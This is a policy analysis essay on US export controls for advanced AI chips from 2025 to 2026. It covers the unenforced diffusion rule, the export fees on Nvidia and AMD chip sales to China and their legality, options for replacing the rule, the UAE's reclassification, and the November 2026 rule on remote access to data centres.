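In late May 2026, an argument began in Washington over whether Chinese companies had been buying the best American chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear that the argument arose from the unenforced rule.

Since November 2023, BIS had required a licence for sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule moved this requirement to another section of the regulations in January 2025 and made it part of the new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, BIS told its staff not to enforce the diffusion rule. Its press release did not mention the older requirement, so an exporter could reasonably wonder whether BIS had suspended that too. The question mattered most in countries such as Malaysia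 and Singapore, where other buyers had not needed a licence under the 2023 controls.

An anonymous paper dated 29 May 2026 warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". On Sunday 31 May, BIS responded that the 2023 requirement still applied and that the policy of non-enforcement had never covered sales to Chinese-owned companies. Freifeld and Potkin, reporting for Reuters, treated this as closing a potential loophole, while a BIS spokesperson said it clarified existing requirements. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a dispute among Trump officials over whether the administration had left the gap open by accident.

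BIS has the stronger legal case. The requirement was in the regulations the whole time, and GAO had confirmed less than three weeks earlier that the diffusion rule was still in effect. This makes it hard to accept officials' concern, reported in The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, that Chinese companies could buy the chips legally. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours stronger controls, describes such sales as illicit but also blames Commerce for partly suspending the controls. Both points could be true, because a sale can break a written rule even when the agency has led the seller to believe the rule won't be enforced.

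It is much less clear how many chips Chinese companies bought this way. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that they had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, "very likely at scale". One unnamed industry source told Reuters that the number was in the hundreds of thousands, but Reuters called the number unclear. If the source is right, Chinese companies may have gained more chips through their subsidiaries in a year than the 200,000 that the administration estimated Huawei could make at home.

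Nvidia said that the guidance changed nothing for it, because Commerce had already sent it a letter requiring a licence for these sales. That is some reason to doubt the highest estimates, but other companies build Nvidia's chips into servers and resell them, and a letter to Nvidia would not necessarily bind those companies.

BIS did not try to undo past sales. It let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, so a Chinese subsidiary that had already installed Blackwells in Malaysia could probably continue to run them. McGuire also complained that the guidance left another gap open. He said TSMC and other chipmakers no longer had to make extra checks that the AI chips they produced were not for Chinese front companies.

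## What should replace the rule, and what has the government done instead?

Harrell has made no known proposal for replacing the diffusion rule. The closest is his remark on *Scaling Laws* about tailoring controls to a dangerous chip, but he was talking about sales to China. He has said much more about export fees, which are payments to the government for permission to export.

In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia and its American rival AMD could sell certain AI chips to China if they gave the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, Trump first asked Nvidia for 20 per cent, and some BIS lawyers learned of the agreement from news reports.

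The agencies that issue licences are supposed to ask whether a sale would harm national security. Harrell's main objection was that a fee would give them a reason to approve harmful sales "because they want the cash". He also argued on *Scaling Laws* that the payment did nothing to reduce the risk, since a chip that would help the Chinese military would help it just as much after Nvidia had paid.

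The incentive was probably weak in this first case. Harrell said the deal would not bring in a huge amount, and Winter-Levy put the government's share in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Winter-Levy also mentioned roughly $15 billion in lost H20 sales, so a 15 per cent share could have been as much as $2.25 billion. But either sum is tiny next to the federal budget, and the officials reviewing licences would not have received the money. The pressure on them would grow if fees spread to many kinds of goods and the government came to depend on the income. Harrell said he would watch for that spread.

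He also thought the fee undercut the administration's case for the sales, according to TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave on 11 August. If the aim was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, it made little sense to make those chips more expensive than Huawei's. But the fee would raise prices for Chinese buyers only if Nvidia passed it on, and Harrell noted on *Scaling Laws* that Nvidia's margins on such an old chip were high enough to absorb the 15 per cent.

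Someone who shared all of Harrell's objections to the fee could still have supported or opposed the diffusion rule. The rule kept the existing presumption against sales to China, and its conditions for buyers elsewhere were security commitments, not money.

### The ban on export taxes

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Harrell traced this clause to colonial resentment of British taxes on American exports. The Supreme Court has read it broadly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. The Court has struck down taxes on export shipping documents and export cargo insurance because they burdened exporting almost as directly as a tax on the goods. It allows general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, and fees that match the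 cost of a government service.

According to Harrell, the State Department charges arms exporters about $4,000 a year to register. Unlike that charge, a fee of 15 per cent of revenue is unrelated to the cost of reviewing a licence.

The arrangement also faces a statutory obstacle. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for most of BIS's controls, forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application. Harrell thought the arrangement was probably illegal if payment was a condition of the licence, though he cautioned that nobody outside the negotiations knew the terms. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not mention the payment. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, thought the legal authority was unclear even for a side deal.

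Harrell also set out how the government might defend the fee. The H20 is made in Taiwan, so a government lawyer could argue that Nvidia was not exporting it from any US state. The chip's design does leave the United States, but it is intellectual property and arguably not an "article". Harrell thought a challenger could probably still win. Vox's *The Nvidia chip deal that has Trump officials threatening to quit* (2025) presents him as more certain, as one of several lawyers who immediately considered the fee clearly unconstitutional.

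Harrell did not expect Nvidia or AMD to challenge the fee in court, because they had agreed to pay it. Nvidia could keep 85 per cent of its revenue from these sales or have no sales at all. Courts hear a case only from someone the government's action has harmed, and he thought that would probably be another exporter that had applied for a licence and received the same demand. If export fees became "institutionalized", he expected such companies to sue eventually.

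Dong (2026) is more optimistic about a challenge, arguing in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that states can sue as well as companies. But the Congressional Research Service points out that a company could win its case and still lose its sales, since the government could refuse the licence. The one lawsuit the Service describes, as of March 2026, came from two Nvidia shareholders who wanted to see company records and did not ask the court to end the arrangement.

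### Three possible replacements

A few days before the diffusion rule was withdrawn, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compared the options for replacing it in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They preferred revising the country tiers. The top tier would include the whole European Union, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland, and other governments would have a stated route into it. India would get a higher cap. Trusted cloud companies would no longer face the 7 per cent limit on computing in any single country, but the overall limit outside close allies would remain.

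Their version was stricter on small orders at first. They worried that a buyer could collect chips through a series of shell organisations, so they suggested cutting the yearly licence-free limit from about 1,700 H100s to 300 and then doubling it each year for three years. That would bring the limit to 2,400, higher than the original.

Another possibility was to negotiate with each country separately. Washington could then ask for whatever it most wanted from each government, such as lower tariffs or an end to investment in Chinese chip companies. This would take a lot of work, because four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can each vote to deny a licence or add conditions, and can take disagreements as far as the president. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy feared that with thousands of applications and no general policy, the government would block exports by accident. They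 also thought it might give away valuable technology for minor trade concessions.

The government could also have limited new controls to the places where smuggling was worst, an option Cooper listed soon after the withdrawal. This would have left most countries alone and been far easier to run. But smugglers can move, and after BIS extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted that controls there would push it elsewhere again, perhaps to India or Latin America.

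| Design | Diversion to China | US leverage | Administrative burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised worldwide tiers | Harder to route around, since every country is covered | Better access in return for known commitments | Complex rules, but fewer individual decisions |
| Country-by-country agreements | Depends on the terms of each deal | Potentially the greatest | Dozens of negotiations and thousands of licences |
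| Controls on smuggling routes | Stronger in listed countries until smugglers move | Little over unlisted countries | Lightest, but BIS must keep updating the list |

Better tracking would make the last of these designs more effective. Egan said on *Scaling Laws* that the signal-timing checks the diffusion rule had suggested to validated companies were already feasible. Officials could use these checks to see where chips were disappearing and concentrate on those routes. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

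The Gulf deals of May 2025 showed how slow individual agreements could be. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not authorise G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips until November 2025. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. Commerce reportedly held back until it had pressed the Emiratis to deliver on their investment pledges, so the delay also gave Washington some leverage.

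The Trump administration has not replaced the AI Diffusion Rule with one worldwide rule. In 2026 it made separate rules for China, for the United Arab Emirates, and for overseas data centres and smuggling routes.

### January 2026: stronger chips for China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, this time for a 25 per cent payment. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. It performs about as many operations a second as the H100, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16).

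The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out its part of the plan on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips going to China or Macau. According to the Federal Register (2026), production for China must not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. Shipments of each product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.

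An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, although Pillsbury notes that the laboratory can test a sample from each batch. This requirement brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government can collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff. Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January under a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. He exempted chips for most uses inside the United States, so it is unclear whether anyone except companies exporting to China pays the tariff.

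The new route changes the constitutional argument that Harrell described. The government can no longer easily argue that the chips never leave from a US state, because they now pass through one on their way to China. But it can now argue that the charge is a tax on imports. The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain, and suggests that a critic could accuse the administration of "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". That criticism seems fair if the only reason to import the chips is to test and tax them before sending them abroad.

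The main strategic criticism is that China gets computing power it cannot yet produce itself. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the British think tank BISI, estimates that Huawei's best chips have only 60 to 70 per cent of the H200's capability. Defenders of the January rule could point to its volume cap and customer checks, which the August 2025 announcement did not include. These are closer to the tailored controls that Harrell mentioned on *Scaling Laws*, but he has made no known comment on the rule. His concern about the licensing agencies still applies, because a licence now leads to a 25 per cent payment. A bill, H.R. 6875, would take the final decision away from those agencies by requiring Congress to approve such licences.

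### July 2026: the United Arab Emirates

On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the United Arab Emirates into Country Group A:5, the export category for traditional US allies in Europe and Asia. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that the change lifted restrictions on advanced chips and on a range of other technology with military uses. G42 could buy chips in very large numbers without the security conditions that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments. Commerce did not make the same change for Saudi Arabia or Israel.

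The change removed much of the leverage that individual negotiation was meant to provide. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had wanted Gulf governments to end their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies in return for access. Just Security found no visible concession on China and no new security commitment, though Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned. The article also points to financial ties between the Trump family and G42's royal owner, and to the danger of building data centres within range of Iranian missiles, which had already hit some data centres in the region.

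The administration may have had reasons beyond chips, since the Emirates had supported it in the war with Iran. The change also ended a licensing process so slow that only a first batch of chips had reached G42 by July. But the government could have fixed the delays by standardizing the security terms, much as the diffusion rule tried to do, instead of dropping them altogether. Harrell does not appear to have commented publicly on the change.

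One risk was that Chinese companies could rent chips in Emirati data centres. Export licences had limited this, but Emirati buyers no longer needed them.

### November 2026: remote access and five more countries

BIS dealt with rented chips four months later. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the gap in the earlier controls to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The agency reaffirmed that position in 2014.

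BIS filed the new interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It restricts exports of the chips themselves. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The rule applies worldwide, so it should cover data centres in the Emirates too. Morrison Foerster adds that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, and that an operator may need a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived.

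At 36,000 TPP a chip, the threshold equals about 333 B200s. Under this part of the rule, a Malaysian cloud company could therefore provide Chinese customers with 300 B200s (10.8 million TPP) without a licence, but would need one to provide 400 (14.4 million TPP).

The threshold also equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of peak speed. It therefore allows ordinary business use while making it very hard to train a frontier model in one place. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres, which would work poorly for training one large model but well enough for running existing ones.

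Egan had proposed something similar in August 2025, when she suggested that American cloud companies rent Chinese firms a limited amount of computing instead of selling them chips. The United States could then cut off access if relations worsened. BIS has now set a limit on renting, but the January rule still allows sales of H200s to China itself.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. This is the design that targets smuggling routes, and Brazil's inclusion fits the prediction that smuggling might spread to Latin America. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, and that the remote-access control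 exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules.

The exemption for American companies repeats a problem with the diffusion rule. A Singaporean cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install next door without one. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, welcomes this as an advantage for American firms. Singapore's government may see it differently, and the exemption gives local companies a reason to look for other suppliers when alternatives exist.

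Much of the criticism concerns how the government made the rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of stating that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This matters because BIS has to interpret the rule and decide on licences. Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026) also describes the wide discretion the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over which buyers need more safeguards. The administration again made a major change without first publishing a proposal, as Biden officials had with the diffusion rule.

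Harrell has made no known comment on the November rule. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February to get a licence. Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers* (2026) also mentions a pending bill in Congress that would quadruple the maximum fines for export violations.
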